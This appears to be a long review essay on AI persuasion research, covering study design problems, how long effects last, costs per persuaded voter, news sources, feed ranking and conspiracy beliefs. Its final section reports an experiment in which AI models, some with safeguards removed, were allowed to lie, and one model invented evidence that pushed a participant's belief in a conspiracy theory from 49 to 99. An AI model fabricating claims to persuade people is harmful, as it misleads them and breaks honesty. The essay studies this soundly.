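Some researchers therefore hide the purpose of the study. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) told 527 Americans they were helping to collect AI training data, and revealed the real aim only at the end. Others present a later survey as an unrelated study, as Kalla and Broockman did when studying canvassing.

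Researchers can also test whether politeness explains the shifts by telling people that the chatbot wants to persuade them. If people were changing their answers to be polite, this warning should make the expected answer more obvious and the shifts larger. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, it made them smaller. The warning also gave people a reason to resist, so politeness may still have played some part, but resistance evidently outweighed it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) found in *Just the Facts* that the effect of AI dialogues on conspiracy beliefs held up when people knew the AI's aim.

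Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect which lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness. This is a good argument for the part that lasted, about 2 of the 13 points. The other 11 could have been real persuasion that faded or politeness that ended with the session. Politeness is less likely to have distorted AI's lead over human persuaders than to have distorted the size of either effect, because nobody told participants which kind of partner they had, and both groups had similar reasons to be polite.

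### The second rating

Ratings also change when nobody tries to persuade anyone. A person who usually rates an act's immorality at about 6 out of 9 may give it an 8 one day, and will probably give a lower number if asked again. Groups of unusually high or low ratings therefore tend to move back toward the average, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

Drift towards the middle of the scale is a particular problem for Teng and colleagues' experiment. Their chatbot argued for leniency when a participant's first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5, so it always pushed in the direction of the drift. For comparison, each participant also rated four acts before and after chatting about a neutral topic, such as cats and dogs. But the main score for the persuasive chats counted any move towards the chatbot's goal as positive, so drift from both ends of the scale raised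 it. The score for the neutral chats counted only upward moves as positive, so downward drift from high ratings and upward drift from low ones partly cancelled out.

A fairer check in the paper's supplement splits the neutral chats by first rating. During the conversations, ratings changed only when the chatbot was trying to change them, so the immediate effect looks real. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings in the neutral condition fell, while those the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between the two conditions narrowed, so some of the change still visible after two weeks would have happened anyway.

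Experiments on policy mostly avoid this problem, because the side the AI argues does not depend on the participant's first answer. The order of the questions could also matter, although Costello and colleagues still found their effect when people rated their belief before giving their evidence for it. Asking for a first rating may even hide some persuasion, because someone who has just entered 40 may not want to look fickle by entering 70.

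### Volunteers, dropouts and paid attention

The people in the expert trials chose to take part, often in several sessions, so they may be unusually willing to listen to a stranger's arguments. AI's lead held in participants' first sessions and in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, so it doesn't seem to depend on one kind of volunteer. But these results provide little evidence about people who would refuse such a conversation.

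Researchers also exclude some volunteers, and doing so after assigning them to groups can bias the comparison. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) describes an experiment in which people talked for five minutes with either a chatbot posing as a typical Republican or one that debated the merits of cats and dogs. The researchers screened out political moderates before assigning chatbots, which only narrows the population the results describe. Their plan also excluded people who sent no messages or repeatedly switched to another browser tab during the chat. If one chatbot was more boring or annoying than the other, this rule would remove more people from its group, and the groups would no longer differ only by chance.

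Dropout causes the same problem. In the expert trials, between 3.5 and 5 per cent of participants left without giving a final answer, and in two of the four experiments the rate was higher with human persuaders than with AI. This higher dropout would make the human persuaders look more effective relative to AI if the people who left were the hardest to persuade, and less effective if they were the easiest.

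Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for this uneven dropout by calculating Lee bounds. Suppose that 98 out of 100 people finish a conversation with AI and 94 out of 100 finish one with a person. The researchers delete the four highest final ratings from the AI group, as if those four people would have left had they met a human, and recalculate AI's lead. Then they put those four back and delete the four lowest. The true lead should lie between the two results, provided that meeting a human never makes anyone less likely to leave. AI's lead stayed above zero even at the lower bound.

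The effect of paying participants for their attention is harder to correct for. They could stop after two exchanges, but they were earning about £12 an hour and typically stayed for six. Suppose a campaign texts voters, and between 0.5 and 2 per cent of them exchange ten or more messages with its chatbot, as one American firm's figures imply. Even if each of those voters moved by 12.9 points, the average shift across everyone who got a text would be between 0.06 and 0.26 points. This reduction does not apply to someone who opens a chatbot to ask her own question, since she reads the answer without being paid.

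### What remains after ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone from the expert trials to answer the same questions again. In the three experiments on policy, 2,782 people, about 69 per cent of the original participants, did so 5 to 10 months after their conversations.

| | Right after the conversation (points) | 5 to 10 months later (points) | 95 per cent interval for the later figure |
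|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders' effect | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 |

People who had talked with AI and people who had talked with a human were equally likely to return. By then, the human persuaders' effect was no longer distinguishable from zero, but AI's effect and its lead over the human persuaders still were. About 14 per cent of AI's effect remained, compared with about 5 per cent of the human persuaders' effect, but these shares are too uncertain to show that persuasion by AI fades more slowly. The researchers had thought it might fade faster, because AI's long, instant messages leave less time to think of objections, but they found no sign that it did.

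The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, so they published no plan for it before collecting the data. But they reused the statistical models preregistered for the original experiments, which limited their freedom to choose an analysis that suited the result. An effect whose interval starts at 0.4 still needs a second study to confirm it.

AI's advantage over canvassers in raising donations was no longer detectable about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations. Participants received a new £1 bonus and could again give some of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked with AI gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked with a canvasser, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0. A small difference may remain, but most of the original 14.7 pence difference has gone.

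Most of the fading probably happens early. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If an effect lost 60 per cent of its remaining size every month, only 1 per cent would be left after five months. In the expert trials, 14 per cent remained at a median of ten months, which suggests a quick drop followed by a much slower one. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues. Early fading also varies, with 57 per cent of the effect remaining at five weeks in Chen and colleagues' experiment on college fees.

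### Why some effects seemed to last and others vanished

Teng and colleagues report that their chatbot's influence on moral judgment grew stronger over two weeks. Among the 47 people who returned, the average rating of acts they had first judged harshly fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation, then to 6.81 two weeks later. The second drop is small enough to be due to chance, as is the further rise in ratings of acts they had first judged mildly. The results are better evidence that the effect did not fade much in two weeks than that it grew.

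They also suggest that AI's influence may outlast that of people, since earlier research found that conformity to other people's opinions disappears within about three days. But their experiment had no human persuaders, and conforming to a group's opinion is different from hearing an argument. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) found that people became more inclined to judge actions by moral rules after talking with a chatbot that favoured rules, but part of this change faded over the same period. The effect of a chatbot that favoured judging actions by their consequences did not detectably fade in that time.

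By contrast, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, found that nearly all of their effects disappeared. In their experiment, 1,983 Americans discussed a political issue with a chatbot that posed as a supporter of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. Talking with an opponent who agreed reduced the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties by 5.3 points, compared with talking to a fellow supporter who agreed. This difference had gone at least four weeks later, when 82 per cent of the participants answered what looked like an unrelated survey. The only remaining effect was that people whose chatbot had posed as a fellow supporter and disagreed with them still saw their party as further from their own views.

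Timing explains some of the contrast. A policy effect that had mostly faded after ten months might have looked fairly stable at two weeks, and Kim and colleagues waited at least twice as long as Teng and colleagues. The participants in Hong Kong were also rating the same eight acts for the third time, so they may have roughly remembered their earlier ratings and repeated them.

The topics probably matter more. Few people hear anything further about a manager who promoted his relative, so nothing pushes their new judgment back. Americans hear about the two parties every day, which can undo the effect of one pleasant chat with an imaginary opponent. Canvassers in Ohio's 2016 Senate race had the same problem, and their initial effect of 6 points was gone by election day. If this is right, AI's influence should last longest on obscure subjects. Researchers could test that by tracking the same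 people's views on obscure and familiar issues for the same number of months.

Some changes may not show up until later. Zhu and colleagues had some participants argue against their own side with a chatbot. Their general tendency to see things from other people's point of view was no higher immediately afterwards, but it had risen slightly two weeks later. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, and the group that did the same task without AI had only ten people, so it is only a reason to keep measuring.

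### Signing petitions

Campaigns want votes, signatures and money, so a changed opinion is of little use to them unless people act on it. In April 2026, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reported two experiments with 14,779 British adults. AI models spent about seven minutes trying to persuade each person to sign a real petition, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. To count as signing, people had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

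The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral conversation. In the first experiment they also raised donations to the organisation by 8 pence on average. These are large effects for seven-minute conversations, but signing a petition is much easier than getting vaccinated or changing one's vote, and the participants were still in a paid study when they signed.

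The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. Both figures are imprecise because they rest on so few data points, and the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first. The correlations also compare methods rather than individuals, so people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign.

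Comparing the strategies gives better evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of the eight ways to get signatures, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies added 23.7.

Opinions changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. Political scientists call changing people's opinions persuasion and getting existing supporters to act mobilisation. AI that mobilises supporters could be very valuable to a campaign without changing what anyone believes.

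If AI is better than people at changing opinions because it fits more claims into a conversation, it may not have the same advantage at getting people to act. It did raise more money for Save the Children than canvassers did, but there it was instructed to explain what a donation achieves rather than give facts about an issue.

### A year of conversations

Nearly all these effects come from a single conversation on each issue, but many people talk to chatbots every week. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because repetition could make a fading effect important or leave it trivial. Suppose that every conversation pushes in the same direction with the same force. The total shift then levels off at

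*total shift = effect of one conversation ÷ (1 − share that remains until the next one)*

If a conversation moves someone by 2 points and 80 per cent of the shift remains a week later, weekly conversations eventually leave them 10 points from where they started. If the conversations are monthly and 40 per cent of the shift remains by the next one, the total is 3.3 points. These numbers are invented, and they assume that every conversation has the same effect, which may be wrong. People may tire of hearing the same arguments, or they may trust a chatbot more as they get used to it. Hölbling and colleagues call for studies that follow people over time to find out which happens.

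A few studies have followed people for several weeks. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italians had four weekly conversations with a chatbot about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation, they said how far it had changed their opinion. The record of 3,080 conversations is useful, but the study had no comparison group without the chatbot, and people are not always good judges of how much they have changed. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 completed all four weeks.

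*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) tested people on true and false information over four weeks. They did better while the AI was helping them, but their accuracy on new items that they judged alone afterwards fell by about 7.7 percentage points a week, perhaps because they had come to depend on the AI or were tired. A study that measured people only while they had help would have missed this decline.

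*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists several other trials lasting three to twelve weeks. These mostly looked at loneliness, intimacy, dependence on the chatbot or how human it seemed, rather than at beliefs about the world. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people may talk differently when they know researchers are recording them. Logs of ordinary use avoid that problem, but researchers cannot tell from them whether a chatbot changed someone's views or those views would have changed anyway.

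A long field experiment would need to combine the strengths of both. Researchers would have to randomise some aspect of people's ordinary chatbot use, for example by paying some of them to give up chatbots for six months or by assigning them versions that answer political questions differently. They would need records of what people asked and which friends, newspapers or searches the chatbot replaced. They would also have to measure beliefs several times in surveys that seem unrelated to AI, and use donation or turnout records to check whether behaviour changed. Comparing AI with people would require some participants to have regular conversations with a human instead.

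Such an experiment would need about 2,450 people in each group at the end to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point difference on a scale with a standard deviation of 25. It would need somewhat fewer if the researchers took first ratings into account. If only 31 per cent stayed to the end, as in *Talk2AI*, the researchers would have to recruit nearly 8,000 people for each group.

AI companies already have enough users for such an experiment. Mitchell and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, note that private companies also own most of the records of long-term use. A company could add a survey of beliefs to those records far more cheaply than a university could build the whole experiment. But the public would then depend on the company to publish a result that made its product look bad.

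## How much of what people read and hear comes through AI

Researchers who study AI persuasion pay people to talk to a chatbot about politics. Outside these studies, people have to choose to use one, and most people who want news still go elsewhere. *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at the University of Oxford, gives results from 97,520 people in 48 markets, most of them countries. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, gives the figures for 2021.

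| Where people get news | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Social media and video networks | 56% | 54% |
| Television | 64% | 52% |
| News organisations' own websites and apps | 63% | 51% |
| AI chatbots | Not asked | 10% |

In 2025, 7 per cent of people used a chatbot for news at least weekly. AI is the main source of news for 1 per cent, while 30 per cent name social media and video networks.

### Who gets news from chatbots

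Television and news sites have each lost 12 percentage points in five years, but chatbots probably did not take much of that audience. Interest in news fell by 13 points over the same period, and people who use chatbots for news are mostly not the ones who lost interest. The Reuters Institute classes 38 per cent of them as "news lovers", its most engaged group, compared with 22 per cent of everyone surveyed. Adding chatbots to social media and video networks raises the combined audience only from 54 to 56 per cent, so roughly eight in ten people who get news from a chatbot also get it from social media. This is close to what *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* predicted, that AI would mostly reinforce people's existing habits.

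The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 17 per cent of the youngest age group use chatbots for news, compared with 5 per cent of the oldest. Use doubled in a year to 14 per cent in South Korea and 12 per cent in Greece, but did not grow in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Germany. The UK has the lowest rate of any market, at 4 per cent, although many of the largest persuasion experiments took place there.

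Only 20 per cent of people trust news from chatbots, compared with 37 per cent for news in general. Forty-four per cent of people who use chatbots trust news from them, as do 17 per cent of those who don't. People who trust chatbots may be more willing to try them, or trying them may build trust, and a survey taken at one time cannot show which. If use builds trust, distrust will fade as more people try chatbots, but if trust has to come first, distrust may keep the audience small for years.

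Among people who get news from chatbots, 42 per cent ask follow-up questions and 35 per cent ask for the latest news. A third ask how reliable a news source is, which could give chatbots an influence that a count of users doesn't measure. Someone who reads a newspaper report and then asks a chatbot whether to believe it counts as a user of both, but the chatbot's answer may determine whether the report has any effect on her.

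### Questions that people don't think of as news

Many more people use chatbots than get news from them. In six countries that the Reuters Institute surveyed in both 2024 and 2025, weekly use of generative AI for any purpose rose from 18 to 34 per cent. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports that about 700 million weekly users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, or about 26 each. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which gave them access to records that outsiders do not have.

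The breakdown of topics shows that little of this use resembles a persuasion experiment. Nearly 80 per cent of conversations fell into three groups: practical guidance, looking for information, and writing. Messages about relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 per cent. Politics had no category of its own, and questions about an election would mostly have counted as looking for information, along with questions about products and recipes. The share of political messages is therefore unknown, but if it were 1 per cent, people would have sent ChatGPT 180 million of them a week.

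Political messages are also too narrow a measure of influence on beliefs. People form beliefs when they ask whether a headache is serious, whether a landlord can keep the deposit or what happened in the Korean War, but they would not describe this to a pollster as getting the news.

People also see AI answers without opening a chatbot. Google now places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the results of many searches. The Pew Research Center (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18 per cent of their Google searches produced a summary, and 58 per cent of the participants saw at least one that month. Participants clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits to results pages with a summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. The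 summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because they may appear more often for questions that a short answer can settle.

Google mostly leaves these summaries out of searches for breaking news but shows them for background questions about the news. A search for last night's air strikes will bring up journalists' reports, but a search for why the war started may bring up an AI's explanation, which could well have more influence on the reader's opinion. The summaries also reach people who never decided to consult an AI. The 10 per cent figure leaves these people out because the survey asked only about standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT.

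Visits to news sites from ordinary Google search results fell by a third between November 2024 and November 2025, according to data on more than 2,500 sites cited by the Reuters Institute. Publishers generally assume that Google's AI summaries are partly responsible. If so, AI is replacing some visits to human-written pages as well as adding to what people read, although it draws on such pages to write the summaries.

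### AI-written pages

It is harder to measure how much AI-written text people come across under human names. Graphite, a marketing firm, tried in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025). It ran 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, through a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. The share classed as AI-written passed 50 per cent in November 2024 and then stopped growing.

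Such programs make two kinds of mistake, so the raw share needs correcting. Graphite found that its detector wrongly flagged 4.2 per cent of articles published before ChatGPT came out, almost all of which people must have written. It missed 0.6 per cent of articles that Graphite had generated with GPT-4o. The correction is

*true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)*

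Half of the articles were flagged. Correcting for a false-alarm rate of 4.2 per cent and a miss rate of 0.6 per cent gives an AI-written share of (0.50 − 0.042) ÷ (1 − 0.006 − 0.042), or about 48 per cent. The miss rate was measured on unedited text from one model. Detectors miss more text when a person has edited it or another model wrote it, so the true share could be higher. It could also be lower, because people's writing may have changed since 2022, partly by imitating AI, which would produce more false alarms.

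More importantly, Graphite counted articles without measuring how many people read them. Many AI-written articles are published to attract search traffic but get almost none. In a separate analysis, Graphite found that people wrote about 86 per cent of the articles appearing in Google's results. Someone who reads only articles found through search engines would therefore see a much smaller share of AI-written text than the web as a whole contains.

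Newspapers are a better guide to what people read. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, examined 186,000 articles from about 1,500 newspapers and estimated that AI had written all or part of 9 per cent of them. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the detector they used. The figure also doesn't measure how much the AI contributed to an article's meaning. A reporter who has AI tidy her account of a council meeting still chose the facts, so the article's influence on readers is mostly hers.

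### How many conversations people need to stay ahead

Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that the number of people a message reaches matters more than how persuasive it is. If one video is three times as persuasive as average, and another is only average but reaches a hundred times as many people, the second has about 33 times the total influence of the first.

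In the expert trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was about 1.8 times as persuasive as humans: a conversation with AI moved people by 12.9 points and one with a human by 7.3, measured immediately afterward. But more than five times as many people get news from television as from chatbots, and for every person who names AI as their main source, 30 name social media and video networks.

The same two figures show how many conversations people would need to hold to have more total influence than AI:

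*human conversations needed per AI conversation = 12.9 ÷ 7.3 ≈ 1.8*

A million such conversations with AI would move opinion by 12.9 million person-points. People would move it more if they held over about 1.77 million conversations.

The break-even number depends on which people do the persuading and when researchers measure the effect. It rises to about 2.7 for random laypeople, who moved opinions by 4.7 points. It would be nearly five based on the effects that remained 5 to 10 months later, which were 1.9 points for AI and 0.4 for people. This estimate of five is very uncertain because the human effect was too small to distinguish from zero. If human persuasion has no lasting effect, no number of separate human conversations would be enough.

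Ordinary chatbot use doesn't belong in this calculation, because usually nobody has told the chatbot to take a side or paid the user to stay. A person who asks a chatbot to explain a tax proposal may read one answer that gives both sides and then leave. If that answer moved her by one point, it would take more than seven such conversations to match one conversation with a human persuader from the trials. No experiment has established how much ordinary use moves people, and the effect could differ a lot between a question about an unfamiliar law and one about a famous politician.

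Ordinary human conversation isn't comparable either, because much of it is between people who know each other. A husband who complains about the government over dinner will probably do it again tomorrow. If his wife already agrees with him, he might keep her opinions from changing, which an experiment that measures change would record as no effect.

The break-even number also doesn't account for which way people are persuaded, although campaign workers on opposing sides partly cancel out each other's effects. It therefore applies much better to a campaign choosing between canvassers and a chatbot than to society as a whole.

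### What it costs to start a conversation

A campaign has to find voters and persuade them to talk to its chatbot. Chen and colleagues included the cost of doing so in their estimate of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for conventional adverts. Hedrih, describing the published version, gives $75 rather than $74. A "persuaded voter" here is one extra person who supports letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees, not an extra vote for a candidate.

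The calculation divides the cost of reaching one person by the chance of persuading them:

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, with adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, with Meta adverts that also offer $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
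| Chatbot, with paid participants from Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

In the trial behind the cost figures for the Meta conversations, Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on adverts and got 55 conversations in which the person typed at least one message. They then offered each participant a dollar and got 102 conversations for about $264. Running the AI cost about five cents per conversation.

The assumed effects are much less certain. In Chen and colleagues' survey experiment, a chatbot and a video of a teacher each raised support by about 5 percentage points, measured about a month later. But people at home may ignore an advert, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of an advert's effect would remain outside a survey. The median answer was 14 per cent, and the answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent. The researchers used the lowest answer, partly because real-world campaign effects are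 usually tiny and experts tend to overestimate them. For chatbots, however, they assumed that the whole effect would remain.

The result comes from this difference. If adverts keep 14 per cent of their effect, they cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the three chatbot methods. They are cheaper than all three if they keep more than about 2 per cent. If adverts and chatbots lose any equal share of their effect, adverts are 48 to 74 times cheaper.

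Chatbots may have some advantage, because people who type a reply are paying attention, while people waiting for a YouTube video may not be watching the advert. But Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than people recruited through Prolific, so chatbots probably lose some of their effect too. The advert's 5-point effect is also a generous estimate for campaign adverts, which usually last 30 to 60 seconds, because the teacher's video lasted three minutes.

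Newer chatbots are more persuasive, but not by enough to reverse this conclusion. In their 2026 benchmark, Chen and colleagues found that conversations with AI were about 1.5 times as persuasive as a human advocate's video on immigration. On the minimum wage, the conversations raised opposition to an increase by 13.6 percentage points, about 2.3 times the estimated 5.9 for a campaign advert tested in the earlier study. If these advantages lasted and nothing else changed, the cost of a persuaded voter would fall to between $21 and $49, still several times the $7 implied by the median expert's guess about adverts.

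Campaigns may also run out of people willing to talk to a chatbot. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert that offered a dollar, 73, or less than 1 per cent, exchanged at least two messages with the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advert to 130 million American adults would produce about 57,000 persuaded voters. A YouTube advert shown to the same number would produce 65,000 on their pessimistic assumption and 910,000 on the median expert's. Prolific has only about 110,000 active American users, enough for 5,500 persuaded voters.

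Nearly all of the chatbot's cost goes on recruiting people, which a company with hundreds of millions of users does not have to do. At five cents a conversation and a 5-point effect, such a company could persuade a voter for about $1. It could not repeat the experiment on all its users, because they would notice an unprompted argument about college fees. But the cost of reaching people protects the public much less from companies whose chatbots they already use than from campaign chatbots.

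### Feed ranking reaches far more people

Social media companies already have this kind of reach. According to the Reuters Institute, 43 per cent of people use Facebook for news, 34 per cent YouTube, 26 per cent Instagram and 20 per cent TikTok. Most users of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok say they see news there only while doing something else, so the news they see depends heavily on which posts the company's software shows them.

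Feed-ranking software usually predicts how a user will respond to each post she could see. It estimates the chance of each kind of response, such as a like or a reply, multiplies each estimate by a weight for that kind of response, and adds the results to get the post's score. The company that runs the feed can change what she reads by changing the weights, without writing or deleting any posts. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. A calm post with a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 2 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.4. An angry post with chances of 10 and 5 per cent scores 0.6, so it appears first. If the company reduces the weight on replies to 2, the calm post scores 0.24 and the angry post 0.20, so the calm post appears first.

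During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to test how such ranking affects political attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave randomly chosen users a feed that showed the newest posts first. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Over three months, those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, including more from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. Yet their political knowledge, views on issues and feelings about the other party did not differ detectably from the control group's.

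Two related experiments changed what appeared in the feed. Nyhan and colleagues cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable effect on eight kinds of attitude (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts (*Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions*, 2023). Users saw much less political news and knew less about current events, but their opinions showed no detectable change.

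These results suggest that using a different feed for three months does little to change people's opinions during a heavily covered election, but they do not show that ranking has no influence. The participants had used the ranked feed for years, so it had already affected which accounts they followed and perhaps what they thought. Everyone else kept the ranked feed throughout, including the politicians and journalists who were writing posts to suit it. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) also pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the researchers did not test its usual ranking.

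Later experiments on X did find effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feed on the user's own computer, so they did not need the company's permission. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, the extension moved these posts down for some of the 1,256 participants and up for others. People who saw fewer of them became about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more became about 2 points colder. The researchers changed the ranking with a specific purpose, whereas a chronological feed changes many things at once, some of which may offset each other.

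*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the lack of effects on Facebook. In 2023, the researchers assigned about 5,000 American users of X to either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed became more conservative in their policy priorities and in their views on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. People who switched the other way did not become less conservative on these issues. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching to the chronological feed. If Facebook's ranking works similarly, an experiment that turns it off after years of use would find little effect, even if turning it on had once changed opinions. Neither switch on X detectably changed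 which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

Ranking only partly determines what people see in a feed. Users also choose whom to follow and what to search for, and some seek out extreme material. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, reject the common belief that algorithms are largely responsible for people's exposure to problematic content.

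On X, activists wrote the posts that made people more conservative, and the ranking determined how many users read them. The experiments measure only the effect of the ranking, by changing the order of posts while keeping the supply roughly constant. By this measure, ranking increases some people's influence at the expense of others, including traditional news organisations in the case of X.

A chatbot answers a question in its own words instead of those of the sources it learned from, while a ranked feed shows the user a named person's post, which she can reply to or look up. That distinction becomes less useful as people post more AI-written text. Authors also learn which posts the software ranks highly and write more like them, so the ranking affects what people say as well as whose posts are seen.

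## Whether AI makes beliefs more or less accurate

A chatbot can have the same persuasive effect whether it talks someone into a falsehood or out of one. Experiments on policy proposals cannot show whether beliefs became more accurate, because questions such as whether a city should charge drivers to enter the centre have no correct answer. Researchers interested in accuracy have therefore studied conspiracy theories, political facts and quiz questions.

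### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A chatbot then tried to change their minds by answering those reasons. The effects were unusually large for this kind of research (0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in two experiments) and had hardly faded two months later. Many psychologists had assumed that brief corrections could not have such effects, because they thought believers were protecting an identity or a distrust of officials rather than weighing evidence.

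In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out why it worked. They randomly assigned 1,290 American believers to one of eight versions. Before the conversation, participants rated their belief at about 82 on average, on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
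|---|---|
| Original version | 10.9 |
| The AI informs people without trying to persuade them | 11.6 |
| The AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| The researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| The researchers tell people that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| People rate their belief before they write out their evidence | 10.3 |
| The statement that people rate leaves out their own evidence | 13.3 |
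| The AI persuades without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts was clearly less effective than the original. In that version, the AI still said the theory was false, but it relied on analogies and appeals to emotion, such as asking people to think about the victims of 9/11.

Two versions of the study tested whether the original result came from how the researchers measured belief. In the original, people wrote their evidence just before the first rating, which might have changed that rating. But when people gave the rating first, it was about the same (82.5, compared with 80.5 in the original). The statement people rated also often included their own evidence, so someone could have lowered her rating because she doubted a photograph she had cited, while still believing in the plot. Leaving the evidence out of the statement did not shrink the effect.

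These comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points or so, so some of the other features may matter a little. A second experiment, with 903 people, found that belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 after a single message tailored to the person's reasons, and 1.4 after a conversation about something unrelated. Of those who began on the "true" side of the scale, 23 per cent ended the full conversation on the "false" side. Most of the others still leaned towards the theory, though often with less confidence.

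Costello and colleagues suggest that people might do as well as the AI if they could supply comparable evidence. They cite other research in which the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. But hardly anyone can supply that evidence, because someone who believes a conspiracy theory might bring up the melting point of steel, the flag on the moon or an obscure court case. The AI seems to do better because it has a relevant answer ready, which is encouraging as long as the answer is true.

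### Talking people into them

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to the same kind of conversation with an AI that argued either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The researchers allowed the AI to lie in all but one experiment, where they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

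| AI model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Change when it argued against (points) | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
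| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

When the AI was allowed to lie, it promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it refuted them. One participant initially rated his belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour at 49. After GPT-4o agreed with him and invented supporting evidence, his rating rose to 99. It fell to 10 after another conversation, in which GPT-4o corrected its false claims.

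That correction was typical. In the first experiment, corrections lowered belief by 19 points, leaving people more sceptical than they had been at the start. But the corrections came straight after the deception and covered each false claim. Someone misled by a chatbot at home is unlikely to get that kind of help.

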